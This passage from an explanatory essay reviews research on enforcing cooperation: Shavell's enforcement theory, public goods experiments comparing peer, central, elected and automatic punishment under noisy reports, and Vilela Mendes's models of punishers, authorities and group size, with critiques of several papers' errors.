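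Deterrence also depends on the ability to punish. Thieves often have too little money for damages to deter them, so the state has to threaten prison. Shavell adds that criminals would often retaliate against private enforcers, and that the same danger hampers public enforcement when it depends on witnesses.

In the invented village, the authority is better suited to deal with the gate-smasher, both because he works at night and because he is dangerous. Enforcement against missed digging is harder to assign. The neighbours know who stayed at home, which favours private enforcement, but the loss is spread over 99 households and none would go to court over its share. Shavell recognises that people who are not victims have weaker reasons to report, and suggests paying them, particularly employees who know about violations inside a firm.

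Rewards may lead people to invent violations, and the authority can discourage this only where it can check. It can inspect a damaged car, but a report of speeding may come with no evidence. Paying private enforcers for each offender they catch could attract too many of them, and would give them no reason to want fewer offences. Shavell therefore thinks that catching offenders suits large organisations with hired staff, public or private. He called much of his explanation of why the law takes the form it does "frankly conjectural", and it rests on reasoning and familiar examples rather than on measurements of how each arrangement performs.

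When too few violations are detected for any available penalty to deter them, an authority can physically prevent them instead. Shavell gives the example of a reservoir that people might pollute, where a fence costs less than posting police around the shore. A lock on the canal's sluice gate might work the same way.

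## Which arrangement worked best in controlled experiments?

Villages and states differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test Shavell's advice. In a laboratory, experimenters can change who detects free-riders or who punishes them and keep everything else the same. Most public goods games, like Fehr and Gächter's, leave out the problem of detection. DeAngelo and Gee made detection uncertain and charged about half of their groups for it.

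### Paying to find out who free-rides

DeAngelo and Gee put 272 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, players got five tokens, which they could keep for $2 each or put in a pot that paid every group member $1 per token.

With *peer detection*, each player could learn only what the player to their right had contributed, while with *group detection* everyone received the same information about the whole group. In both cases, a player who had kept any tokens went undetected one time in three. Full contributors were always detected, on the assumption that people don't hide good behaviour.

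Players could punish only someone who had been caught in this way, and it cost them $1 for every $3 they took from that person. In groups with *neighbour sanctions*, each player could punish only the player to their right. In groups with *concentrated sanctions*, everybody's penalties fell on the lowest contributor who had been caught.

Some groups got detection automatically. In the others, each player received an extra dollar and could keep it or spend it on detection. One dollar let a player watch their neighbour. Group detection needed a dollar from each of the four members. If anyone refused, nobody learned anything and everyone kept their dollar. The table shows average contributions out of five tokens.

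| Detection | Sanctions | Automatic detection | Paid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Neighbour | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| Peer | Concentrated | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Group | Neighbour | 2.49 | 1.71 |
| Group | Concentrated | 2.94 | 1.73 |

When detection was automatic, peer and group detection led to similar contributions. When players had to pay for detection, contributions under group detection fell to about 1.7 tokens, close to the 1.56 that Andreoni and Gee recorded in a similar game without punishment. Groups funded group detection only once in 160 rounds.

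Players who contributed less to the pot were less willing to pledge money to group detection, because a free-rider who pledges a dollar helps pay for a two-in-three chance of exposing himself. Free-riders and generous contributors paid for peer detection about equally often. There, a free-rider's dollar exposes only his neighbour and does not change his own chance of detection. He may even profit, because a penalised neighbour may contribute more next time. Under concentrated sanctions, exposing a neighbour who contributed even less also draws the penalties away from him.

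Free-riders' reluctance is only part of the explanation, though. On average, 34 percent of players pledged a dollar for group detection, while 26 percent paid for peer detection. Pledging was less of a commitment, since players got the dollar back if the group fell short. The main difference was that each payment for peer detection worked on its own, while group detection needed four pledges at once. Groups with peer detection therefore still observed an average of 0.92 players a round. If each player pledges independently with a probability of 34 percent, all four do so in about 1.3 percent of rounds (0.34⁴).

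DeAngelo and Gee required unanimity so that a chance of seeing one player's contribution cost the same under both systems. They argue that a looser rule would have made group detection even rarer. In a pilot with different players, 27 percent pledged when all four had to agree, but only 14 percent did when three were enough. They overlook that a looser rule also requires fewer pledges. If players decide independently, a 27 percent rate produces four pledges in about 0.5 percent of rounds, and a 14 percent rate produces at least three in about 1 percent. The pilot therefore suggests that group detection would have stayed very rare, but not that it would have become rarer. The pilot was also small, with 24 players under one rule and 26 under the other, and the difference in pledge rates was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

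Real authorities rarely depend on unanimous pledges. A tax evader can vote against funding the tax agency, but he can't block it alone, and he has to pay for it if he loses the vote.

The result for peer detection is more surprising, because contributions held up even though groups detected 63 percent fewer players when they had to pay. Players couldn't tell whether the neighbour on their left was watching, and this uncertainty may have kept free-riders cautious. With group detection, everyone knew it had failed as soon as they got their dollar back.

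Players also punished more heavily when detection was rare. Across all groups with automatic detection, players were open to punishment 38.6 percent of the time and lost an average of $3.16 when they were. With paid detection, the figures were 7.8 percent and $6.15. The larger penalties did not make up for the rarer detection, and the expected sanction fell from $1.22 to $0.48.

Peer detection with concentrated sanctions produced high contributions whether or not players had to pay for detection. DeAngelo and Gee compare it to neighbours reporting a loud party to the police, and recommend it as a fairly safe choice when nobody knows whether people will pay for detection. Contributions did not differ significantly from those under the other successful combinations. Net earnings were nearly the same in all eight versions, since groups that contributed less also spent less on detection and punishment.

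### Compulsory monitoring and automatic fines

*How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) removed the free-riders' veto in an online experiment where 932 people played in groups of four for five rounds. Each player had ten tokens a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. The instructions described eight tokens or more as a high contribution. Each player also had a deposit of six tokens, which they could lose as a penalty.

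Players in the monitored groups received an extra token for monitoring. They had to spend it under central monitoring, as with a tax, but could choose whether to spend it under decentralised monitoring. Monitoring revealed each player's contribution with a probability of two-thirds.

Goeschl and colleagues combined this with three kinds of punishment for low contributors whom monitoring had caught:

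- **Self-punishment:** low contributors decided for themselves whether to give up their deposit.
- **Peer punishment:** each member who had paid for monitoring could take two tokens from the deposit, at no cost.
- **Delegated punishment:** the computer took the whole deposit, provided that at least one member had paid for monitoring.

| Punishment | Monitoring | Contribution (of 10) | Net payoff |
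|---|---|---|---|
| Self | None (baseline) | 6.57 | 19.48 |
| Self | Decentralised | 6.79 | 20.21 |
| Self | Central | 6.51 | 19.58 |
| Peer | Decentralised | 6.95 | 19.91 |
| Peer | Central | 7.24 | 19.71 |
| Delegated | Decentralised | 7.92 | 20.44 |
| Delegated | Central | 7.81 | 19.82 |

In Goeschl's experiment, delegated punishment produced the highest contributions under both kinds of monitoring, and monitoring without a credible punishment didn't raise contributions. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of monitoring, even under peer punishment, where DeAngelo and Gee had found a 35 percent gap between paid peer detection and paid group detection. This is probably because Goeschl's players could not refuse to fund central monitoring. If so, DeAngelo and Gee's gap reflects how groups pay for detection rather than who detects more violations.

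Decentralised monitoring led to higher net payoffs because it was cheaper. Under delegated punishment, players spent an average of half a token on monitoring instead of a whole one. One payment was enough to activate the fine. If each of the four players pays half the time, at least one pays in 94 percent of rounds (1 − 0.5⁴), so groups got nearly the same enforcement at half the price. The half-token saving accounts for most of the gap between the net payoffs of 20.44 and 19.82.

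Baseline players seem not to have received the extra token for monitoring, so part of the advantage of decentralised monitoring over the baseline is money that its players received and didn't spend.

Purely selfish players would have ignored even the automatic fine, because contributing eight tokens instead of none cost 4.8 tokens, while the expected sanction was at most 4 (two-thirds of 6). Contributions nevertheless averaged almost 8 under delegated punishment. Goeschl and colleagues suggest that the eight-token standard gave players a common target, which would also explain why the baseline was higher than in most such games.

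The computer did better than peers partly because it punished every violation. Peers punished only 47 percent of the time, although punishing cost them nothing. The rules also protected everyone who had contributed eight tokens, so nobody could punish a cooperator by mistake, out of spite or in revenge. This avoided the worst problems of peer punishment, as well as the risk that an official given the power to punish will abuse it or not bother to use it.

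### One person in charge

The central punisher was a person in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, by Fischer, Grechenig and Meier. They divided 240 students in Bonn into groups of five that played for 30 rounds. Four members could contribute to the pot. The fifth, whom the experimenters called the authority, received a share but couldn't contribute. In half the groups only the authority could punish, and in the other half the four contributors could punish one another. Punishment cost the group the same in both versions.

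When players had accurate information, contributions were close to the maximum in both versions, and punishment and earnings did not differ significantly. With only eight groups in each version and so little room for improvement, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Players also received new numbers every round and did not learn who had punished them. This left little opportunity for revenge, so the experiment was a weak test of the advantage an authority has in being safe from it.

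Fischer and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments that also gave the power to punish to one person picked at random. Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter found higher contributions when everyone could punish, as did Nosenzo and Sefton. O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt found no significant difference in contributions, but groups with peer punishment wasted more money on it. The selected person stayed the same throughout Carpenter's experiment but changed every round in O'Gorman's, where punishment was also more expensive.

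When only one person can punish, such as a canal guard, results vary more from group to group because each group depends on that person's willingness to act. In a group of four neighbours who can all punish, the other three can make up for one who never does.

Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) point out in *Promoting Cooperation* that a sole punisher can't leave the work to somebody else, which removes second-order free-riding among punishers. A sole punisher also won't accidentally duplicate punishments, as several peers might. They add that he may punish too little if he can keep the money set aside for enforcement, and too much if he can keep the fines. They also describe an experiment by van der Heijden and colleagues in which a team leader decided how to divide the team's earnings. On average, having a leader raised contributions by 73 percent and earnings by 37 percent, but cooperation broke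 down in teams whose leaders divided the money unfairly.

### When some reports are wrong

Experimenters use *noise* to mean errors in what players learn about one another. On the canal, noise could come from a smudged attendance list or a neighbour who mistakes one man for another at dawn.

Fischer and colleagues repeated their comparison with reports that were correct only 75 or 50 percent of the time. An incorrect report showed some other contribution, picked at random. At 75 percent, peers punished much more than the authority did in the first half of the game and kept contributions higher in the second half. Groups with peer punishment did not end up significantly richer, because they had spent so much on punishing. At 50 percent, the two arrangements led to similar results, and contributions under both were lower than with accurate reports.

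Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, calculated why errors do so much damage. In their game each member has 20 units, and the pot grows by a factor of 1.6. Suppose that the punisher wants everyone to contribute all 20 and punishes in proportion to how far a report falls short. For each unit of shortfall, the number of punishment points that just removes the gain from free-riding is

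*k* = (10*c* − 16) / (3*c*(11λ − 1))

Here *c* is the number of members and λ is the probability that a report is correct. Each point takes 3 units from the target and costs the rest of the group 1 unit.

With five members and perfect reports, *k* is about 0.227. A member reported as contributing nothing then receives 4.5 points and loses 13.6 units, which equals what he gained by keeping his money, since he saved 20 units but gave up the 6.4 that his contribution would have returned.

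As reports become less reliable, the penalty has to rise, because some free-riders will be reported as contributors and some contributors will be punished as free-riders. The next table applies the formula to a group of five. The last column shows the average cost of mistaken punishment per member in a round when everybody contributes everything.

| Correct reports | Penalty for a reported contribution of 0 | Cost of mistakes per member |
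|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 11.1 |

Each member earns 32 units when everyone contributes and 20 when nobody does, so each gains 12 from cooperation. Mistaken punishment uses up about a tenth of that gain if a tenth of reports are wrong, and nearly all of it if half are wrong. With half wrong, the group would also need about 14 of its 15 available punishment points in an average round, and more than 15 in an unlucky one. Neither peers nor an authority can overcome this, because both rely on the faulty reports.

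### Requiring several people to agree

Juries and village meetings try to avoid mistakes by requiring several people to agree before they punish anyone. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) tested this idea with 252 participants in Utrecht in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*. Players in groups of six either contributed all 20 of their points or kept them, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. A punishment took 6 points from the target and 2 from each punisher. In some sessions a player could punish alone, while in others at least two or at least three players had to choose the same target. The two-person rule is the one in Vilela Mendes's 2004 model.

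In half the sessions, each player had a 20 percent chance of seeing any other player's choice wrongly. The errors were independent, so two players could disagree about what a third had done. Suppose three members are willing to punish anyone they see free-riding. If each can act alone, a contributor has a 49 percent chance of suffering at least one mistaken punishment. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.8 percent, but a real free-rider escapes almost half the time because all three must see his choice correctly.

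The table compares each rule with the same game without punishment. Cooperation is the change in the probability that a player contributed, in percentage points, and earnings are in points per round.

| Punishers needed | Cooperation, accurate reports | Earnings, accurate reports | Cooperation, noisy reports | Earnings, noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +42 | +2.9 | +30 | −1.7 |
| Two | +71 | +12.6 | −3 | −2.6 |
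| Three | +77 | +16.9 | +4 | −1.3 |

Requiring agreement worked very well when everyone could see what had happened, but noise removed the benefit. Under both rules that required agreement, players were roughly 70 percentage points less likely to punish an apparent free-rider when reports were noisy, so too few punishments reached the threshold. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected the two-person rule to work best with noise, assuming that people would punish more readily if others had to confirm their judgement. When players could punish alone, they kept punishing and cooperation rose, but the cost of punishment left them worse off than if they had never been able to punish.

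Ambrus and Greiner found the opposite in a similar experiment, where majority voting on punishment raised cooperation with and without noise. Their groups had five members who stayed together, and only 10 percent of reports about contributors were wrong. Free-riders never appeared as contributors, and all members saw the same reports. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think these differences explain the conflict, since it is easier to agree on whom to punish when no report shows a free-rider as a contributor. Farmers on a canal are more like the players in Utrecht, because one may have seen the absent man leave at noon while another remembers him digging at nine. Unlike those players, though, the farmers can talk about what they saw.

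### Where people choose to live

Nicklisch and colleagues also let players choose between arrangements. They divided 330 participants in Bonn into populations of eleven and randomly picked one person in each to be the authority. Every four rounds, the other ten chose one of three places to play: one where only the authority could punish, one where members could punish each other, and one where nobody could punish. Moving was free, and players saw the past contributions and earnings in all three places before choosing. The authority received the members' average earnings from the game before punishment, and so had a reason to make them contribute, but did not pay for the punishment.

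At least two-thirds started in the place without punishment, and many left it over the next few rounds. Where they went depended on the reports:

- With perfect reports, peer punishment was the most popular.
- With 90 percent correct reports, the three places attracted similar numbers, and the authority's was slightly ahead.
- With 50 percent correct reports, the place without punishment remained the most popular.

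People left groups with peer punishment when contributors were punished, and avoided authorities who punished contributors. When reports on members were imperfect, authorities who rarely punished members with good reports attracted most of the population. Authorities set penalties close to the level needed to deter free-riding, while peers usually punished more. The popularity of central punishment therefore depended on how each authority behaved, which varied because the experimenters had picked the authorities at random.

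Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups vote instead of moving. Their 475 participants in Hangzhou, China, played in groups of five, first without punishment, then with peer punishment and then with a central authority. The groups then voted four times on which kind of punishment to use. The authority was a computer that fined everyone it recorded as a free-rider 16 points, from an endowment of 20. Having the authority cost each member 3 points a round. In the main version, players could contribute only all or nothing.

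The researchers introduced errors into the reports given to peers, to the authority, to both or to neither, depending on the group. In groups with errors, 10 percent of these reports were wrong, showing a contributor as a free-rider or a free-rider as a contributor.

| Who received reports with errors | Share of groups choosing the authority |
|---|---|
| Nobody | About half |
| Only peers | More than 90% |
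| Only the authority | About 30% |
| Both | About 70% |

Groups preferred the authority or their peers, whichever was better informed. When both were equally badly informed, groups tended to prefer the authority. Errors reduced earnings by about 20 percent under peer punishment, compared with about 12 percent under the authority, partly because some peers became reluctant to punish anyone.

With a 10 percent error rate, the fine was still just large enough to deter free-riding under the condition (*p* − *e*)*f* > *g*. Free-riders were fined 90 percent of the time and contributors 10 percent of the time, so free-riding raised a player's expected fine by 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 points, slightly more than the 12 points it gained. At an error rate of 12.5 percent, the two amounts would have been equal. The authority's success with noise therefore depended on the researchers having set a high enough fine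 in advance.

Earlier earnings did not fully explain the votes. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people would rather receive a mistaken fine from an impersonal system than from a neighbour, and would rather not be the neighbour who imposes one, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, people might prefer a central authority even when it knows no more than the neighbours.

The votes are consistent with Nicklisch and colleagues' finding that errors make peer punishment less popular, but support for the authority was much stronger in Hangzhou. One likely reason is that Markussen's computer followed a fixed rule, whereas a player who moved in Bonn had to trust a stranger who could punish anyone. Players in Bonn could also choose to have no punishment, which was not an option on the ballot.

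### Elected punishers and agreed standards

Real authorities usually have more discretion than a computer, and people often have some say in who holds the power. In *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2017) studied a punisher whom the members elected. The 128 students in Zurich, mostly in populations of twelve, could move freely between four places at the start of each of 20 rounds. One place had no punishment, and another had the kind of peer punishment that Fehr and Gächter had made standard.

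In the other two places, members first said how much each person should contribute. Everyone then saw the average answer, which was a request they could ignore. In one of these places members punished each other, and in the other they elected one member each round to do all the punishing and shared the cost.

Hardly anyone ever chose ordinary peer punishment. In the first round, 37 percent of players chose no punishment and 36 percent chose peer punishment with a stated standard, while most of the rest chose the elected punisher. Within a few rounds, more than 80 percent of players had moved to the two arrangements with a stated standard, which were peer punishment with a standard and the elected punisher. In both, players contributed about 90 percent of their money in the first round and soon almost all of it. Elected punishers did not punish people who had contributed more than average,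 but peers still sometimes did.

About 55 percent of the players who settled in these two places chose the elected punisher, and about 45 percent chose peer punishment. The eleven populations differed widely. In four, everyone ended up under the elected punisher, and in six, at least two-thirds chose peer punishment.

Fehr and Williams cite an experiment by Fehr and Schurtenberger in which requests for a given contribution made no difference when players could not punish. They suggest that where punishment is possible, requests may help players settle on a common standard, and that a high average request may make low contributions seem less legitimate and the threat of punishment more credible. Peer punishment on the canal might also work better if the households agreed in advance that everyone owes two days.

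To find out how much depended on who moved where, Fehr and Williams assigned another 128 students to the same sequences of moves that the original players had made. Contributions started lower than the original players' and took about twelve rounds to catch up. When players could choose, the most cooperative were the first to move to the places with a stated standard, and they asked for high contributions from the start. The high early contributions therefore depended a good deal on people's freedom to join others like themselves. Villagers who inherit fields next to a particular canal have much less of this freedom.

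The kind of central punisher also helps to explain why these experiments disagree about whether central or peer punishment works better.

| Experiment | Central punisher | Contributions compared with peer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Goeschl and colleagues | Computer with a fixed rule | Higher |
| Nosenzo and Sefton | One member, picked at random | Lower |
| Fischer and colleagues | One member, picked at random | Similar, but lower late in the game at 75% accuracy |
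| Fehr and Williams | Member elected every round | Both close to the maximum |

A computer that always applies the rule does better than peers who often leave offenders unpunished. A punisher picked at random may be lazy or unfair, and the group cannot replace them. Players in Gross and colleagues' work avoided this by voluntarily giving power to members who had already punished free-riders, although some groups chose badly.

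An election lets a group replace a bad punisher, but the result still depends on the voters and candidates. In Fehr and Williams's experiment, students who were assigned a place to play elected much less cooperative punishers than students who chose where to play.

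## Do larger societies need a central authority?

The laboratory experiments that compared central and peer punishment used groups of a dozen people at most, so they can't show what happens when a society grows to thousands. Vilela Mendes studied this question with mathematical models. He published the first in 2004, added authorities to it with Carlos Aguirre in 2009, and returned to both models in 2025.

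### How much a self-interested member shirks

Vilela Mendes began with a simplified version of a model that the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis had built to represent small bands of hunter-gatherers. A group has *N* members and two types of people. *Punishers* always do their full share of the common work and punish anyone who doesn't. *Self-interested members* choose what fraction of the time to shirk, σ, by making the following sum as small as possible:

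*B*(σ) = *b*(σ) + *sf*σ − *q*(1 − σ)/*N*

The first term is the effort of working, which falls from *b* for someone who never shirks to zero for someone who always does. The second is the expected sanction as the member sees it, which grows with the fraction of punishers in the group, *f*, and the weight he gives to punishment, *s*. The last term is his share of his own output, where *q* is the output of a full day's work.

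He shirks a little more as long as the effort he saves is worth more than the extra punishment and lost output. In the model, the first hour off saves the most effort and later hours save less. When *b* is 1, the best choice is

σ = 1/√(*sf* + *q*/*N*) − 0.618

If the formula gives less than 0, he never shirks, and if it gives more than 1, he always does. When *s* = 3, *q* = 2 and 30 percent of a group of 20 are punishers, the sum under the root is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so he shirks 38 percent of the time.

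The table also shows what each type ends up with, using the penalties from *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009). A member who shirks all the time loses 4 units multiplied by the share of punishers, and the punishers together lose 0.1 units by punishing him. In the last column, the chance of punishment is halved.

| Punishers in the group | Time that self-interested members shirk | Punisher's payoff | Self-interested member's payoff | Same, if punishment is half as likely |
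|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 6% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 85% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Types with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation, because they have more children or because others copy them. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre found a tipping point when punishers make up about 57 percent of the group. Below that, their share shrinks until none are left and the common work collapses. Between 57 and 85 percent, their share grows. Above 85 percent nobody shirks, so punishers and self-interested members earn the same and their shares stay constant. Punishment therefore never removes the self-interested members. They work because they fear the punishers, and Vilela Mendes warned that they could take over later if the social structure changed.

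In Vilela Mendes's model, a lone punisher in a group of 20 gains 0.1 units from the common work but loses 1 unit through his own effort and another 1.9 by punishing the other 19 members. Vilela Mendes called this burden improbable. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model avoids it by letting punishers wait until enough others are willing to join them.

Since a few punishers can't spread within a group, Vilela Mendes looked to competition between groups. If many groups form at random from a mixed population, only those that happen to start above the tipping point keep producing anything, and they outlast the rest. In his later paper, he preferred Choi and Bowles's explanation that readiness to sacrifice for one's own group and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together through war, although neither would have survived alone.

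### Why punishers need to know one another

In a small band, everyone can watch everyone else. Vilela Mendes modeled a larger society as a network in which each person is linked to about *k* others. Only a person's direct contacts can see him shirk, and they punish him only if at least two of them are punishers who are linked to each other.

The network starts as a ring where everybody knows their nearest neighbours. The modeller then replaces each link, with probability β, by a link to a random person on the ring. People keep the same number of contacts on average, but as β rises, *clustering*, the probability that two of a person's contacts know each other, falls.

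For example, suppose a shirker has ten contacts, six of them punishers, who form 15 possible pairs. On the original ring, two-thirds of these pairs are linked on average, so about ten pairs can punish him. In a society of 1,000 people with entirely random links, only about one pair in a hundred is linked, so there is an 86 percent chance that no two of his six punishers know each other and he escapes punishment.

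When Vilela Mendes ran the model from different starting points, punishers either settled at a stable share of the population or died out, and the common work stopped. The more random the links, the more often they died out. His simplified version, which replaces the network with its average clustering, *C*, gave the same results. In this version, a self-interested member weighs the expected sanction as *sfC* instead of *sf*. If 70 percent of a group of 20 are punishers, such a member shirks 6 percent of the time when all of them know one another (*C* = 1), 20 percent when two-thirds of the pairs do, and all the time when only a tenth do.

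The 2004 paper swaps the labels on the two payoff formulas for this simplified version. The formula labeled as the punishers' payoff contains the penalty for shirking, and the one labeled as the shirkers' payoff contains the cost of punishing. The text also says that a shirker's work is inversely proportional to the number of punishers around him, but the formula makes it directly proportional, which is the only reading that fits the model. Neither error changes the argument.

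Vilela Mendes applied the idea to stories of a crowd walking past a mugging in daylight. He suggested that the passers-by may be punishers who hold back because they are surrounded by strangers they don't trust and can't talk to, not because they are selfish. Similarly, passengers standing alone on the platforms in Cologne rarely confronted someone who littered. Vilela Mendes added that modern societies connect almost anyone to anyone else through a few acquaintances, but that a person's acquaintances don't necessarily know one another.

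The model makes it difficult for punishers to find one another because it randomly reassigns everyone's position in the network after each generation. Real punishers could become friends, join the same association or move to the same street, and would then agree to punish more easily than in the model.

### Growth, collapse and the first authorities

Vilela Mendes and Aguirre dropped the network and assumed that the chance of punishment falls as the group grows:

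*p*(*N*) = √((1 + δ)/(1 + δ*N*/*N*₀))

Here *N*₀ is the starting population and δ sets how fast monitoring weakens. The population grows faster when people are better off. The model starts with 20 people, 70 percent of them punishers, and nobody in charge.

At first the punishers keep shirking low, their share rises and the group prospers. But prosperity makes the group larger, which makes punishment less likely. Self-interested members then begin to earn more than punishers, as in the last column of the table, and become more common. With fewer punishers, each self-interested member also shirks more. Output falls, and the group eventually collapses.

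In a second run, Vilela Mendes and Aguirre introduced *authorities* when the share of punishers dropped below 50 percent. Authorities watch and punish but do no common work. They impose a penalty of 11 units, compared with 4 for ordinary punishers, and take a share of what the others produce. The researchers held the population constant from this point and limited authorities to 20 percent of it. The share of punishers kept falling for a while, then recovered, and the group settled at a high average payoff. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre called this the emergence of government.

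### The tragedy of authorities

Vilela Mendes and Aguirre then removed the 20 percent limit. The authorities kept multiplying until too few people were left to produce anything, and the group collapsed again. They called this the *tragedy of authorities*.

Authorities multiply because of their payoffs. Once fear of punishment has everyone working, authorities have almost nobody to punish, so they lose almost nothing by doing the job and still receive their share. The next table assumes that nobody shirks and that authorities take the same share as everyone else.

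| Authorities in the population | Each authority gets | Each worker gets, after effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When authorities make up 20 percent of a society, each gets more than twice as much as a worker, so their share of the society doubles to 40 percent in one generation and to 80 percent in the next. Workers then get too little to make up for their effort, and they disappear. A society with 20 percent authorities is also a fifth poorer than a small band in which neighbours prevent all shirking themselves. A similar collapse follows if the number of authorities stays limited but each one takes a growing share of the output.

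The researchers set the 20 percent limit, and nobody inside the model enforces it. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre recognised the old question of who controls the controllers. They thought democracy could in principle hold rulers to account, but warned that economic power easily escapes democratic control and that politicians can use local loyalties to justify many new layers of offices. In 2025, Vilela Mendes described autocracy as an extreme tragedy of authorities.

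Vilela Mendes and Aguirre also compared their result with *elite overproduction*, the historians' idea that a surplus of people who expect high positions causes some revolutions. An aristocracy that lives off everyone else's work fits the tragedy of authorities, but unemployed graduates don't, because they receive no share of the output and are protesting against those who do.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found a related danger in experiments. When they paid outsiders to punish selfish players, the punished players contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that this happens because the target can't tell whether a paid punisher cares about the norm or wants the money. Groups didn't foresee this and rewarded severe punishment, which made them worse off. In the model, the damage comes instead from authorities eating what the others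 produce, but in both cases enforcement fails when punishing becomes a good way to earn a living.

### What the models assume

The 2009 model can't show that monitoring gets weaker in larger societies, because Vilela Mendes and Aguirre assumed it in their formula for *p*(*N*). They chose the formula for illustration and gave no value for δ, which determines how large a group can get before monitoring weakens. The chance of punishment has halved by the time the group reaches 140 people if δ is 1, or 680 people if δ is 0.1.

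The formula for *p*(*N*) also affects only the payoffs. Self-interested members in the 2009 model choose how much to shirk as if the chance of punishment were the same in a city as in a band of 20. When 70 percent of the group are punishers, a self-interested member still shirks 6 percent of the time after his real chance of punishment has halved, but he would shirk 31 percent of the time if he noticed the change. His payoff advantage over the punishers would then be larger, so correcting this flaw would probably speed up the collapse. In the simplified 2004 model, members do take weaker monitoring into account through the clustering term.

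A more serious problem is that the 2009 model assumes size weakens the neighbours' monitoring but not the authorities'. An authority is as likely to catch a shirker among 10,000 people as among 20. Vilela Mendes had written five years earlier that authorities are sometimes ineffective at monitoring, but the model leaves out that part of his claim. Authorities who make up 20 percent of the population take 2.2 units from a full-time shirker in a society of any size. Punishers who make up half the population take 2 units in the original band, but only 1 unit once growth has halved their chance of punishing. The authorities' success therefore follows largely from the assumptions.

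The model also leaves out retaliation. Punishing lowers the payoff of both punishers and authorities, but nobody strikes back at them. The model represents the authorities' extra force only as a heavier penalty, so it doesn't test whether punishers need an authority to protect them from revenge.

The models show that peer punishment fails in a growing society if monitoring weakens fast enough and nobody changes how it works. Whether monitoring really weakens this way is an empirical question. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Vilela Mendes called the emergence of government "a mathematical necessity" in these models. That is too strong even for the models, because he and Aguirre switched the authorities on by hand and didn't let the group try anything else, such as splitting into smaller units that police themselves.

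### Groups of five and ten

Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, tested group size and monitoring separately. He had 735 people play a public goods game with punishment for ten rounds, in groups of five or ten that he reshuffled every round. Players could monitor and punish everyone else in their group, half of the others, only one other person, or nobody.

The larger groups contributed at least as much as the smaller ones. When players could monitor all or half of the others, contributions stayed near their starting level in groups of five but rose to nearly 100 percent by the end in groups of ten. When each player could monitor only one other person, contributions were no higher than without punishment.

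Players in groups of ten did leave more of the punishing to others. Carpenter estimated that, after adjusting for how much free-riding they saw, they spent about 2.5 francs (laboratory money) less on punishment per round than players in groups of five. The overall average was 2.81 francs. But in the larger groups more people also watched each free-rider, which made up for the difference.

The number of people who could punish a free-rider also affected how he responded. Free-riders whom half the group could punish raised their contributions almost twice as much per punishment point as free-riders whom everyone could punish. Free-riders whom only one person could punish responded least. Carpenter thought that people give in to what looks like a shared norm but resist a single critic.

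This fits the rule in Vilela Mendes's network model that one punisher isn't enough. In a group of five, half of the others is two people, and two watchers worked where one had failed. However, Carpenter's players didn't have to agree before punishing. One watcher can also sometimes help. Peer detection worked in DeAngelo and Gee's experiment, perhaps because groups stayed together and a player might meet the same punisher again.

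The larger groups' success may come partly from the rules. As in Fehr and Gächter's game, each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings, and free-riders in large groups had more to lose. Suppose everyone else contributes all 20 francs and each franc in the pot pays every member 0.75. A lone free-rider earns 80 francs in a group of five and 155 in a group of ten, so the first point, which costs the punisher 1 franc, removes 8 francs in the small group and 15.5 in the large one. Carpenter's groups of ten where each franc paid 0.375 allow a fairer comparison, because a lone free-rider there would earn 87.5 francs. Those groups also ended with nearly full contributions.

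The experiment suggests that the number of members matters less than how many of them can see each violation. But it can't show whether the watchers must be a large fraction of the group or just more than one person, because half of a group of ten is only four or five people. In the Javanese villages that Olken studied, half of the adults would be more than 1,200 people, too many to witness what any one person does on a village road.

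### Nursing homes that are "too big to monitor"

Tchuente (2025), in *Too Big to Monitor?*, argues that local oversight breaks down beyond a certain size and tests this with American nursing homes. In the theory, a regulator can monitor a network of *n* homes locally, which is cheaper, or centrally, which costs more but strengthens the tendency of each home to work harder when the others do. Tchuente calls this tendency complementarity, and its strength under central monitoring is λ, a number between 0 and 1. The best result the regulator can achieve is

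*W* = *n*/(1 − λ) + *n*²φ²/(2*K*(1 − λ)²)

where φ is how well monitoring works and *K* is how much it costs. For local monitoring, λ is zero.

Tchuente concludes that central monitoring needs less complementarity to be the better choice in larger networks. The proof mistakenly treats the value of local monitoring as proportional to *n*, but Tchuente's formula for that value also has a term in *n*². Including that term reverses the conclusion. For example, if φ is 1 and central monitoring costs twice as much as local monitoring (*K* = 2 instead of 1), central monitoring needs a λ of at least 0.19 in a network of two homes and at least 0.27 in a network of ten. If λ is 0.25, central monitoring is better for networks of fewer than six homes and worse for larger ones.

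The data don't fill the gap. Tchuente counted how many homes in each county the federal regulator had placed in its programme for persistently poor performers, and found that this count rose much faster once a county had more than about seven homes. However, the estimate in the main analysis, 2.20 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to nine. For chains of homes under one company, the break came at 34 homes.

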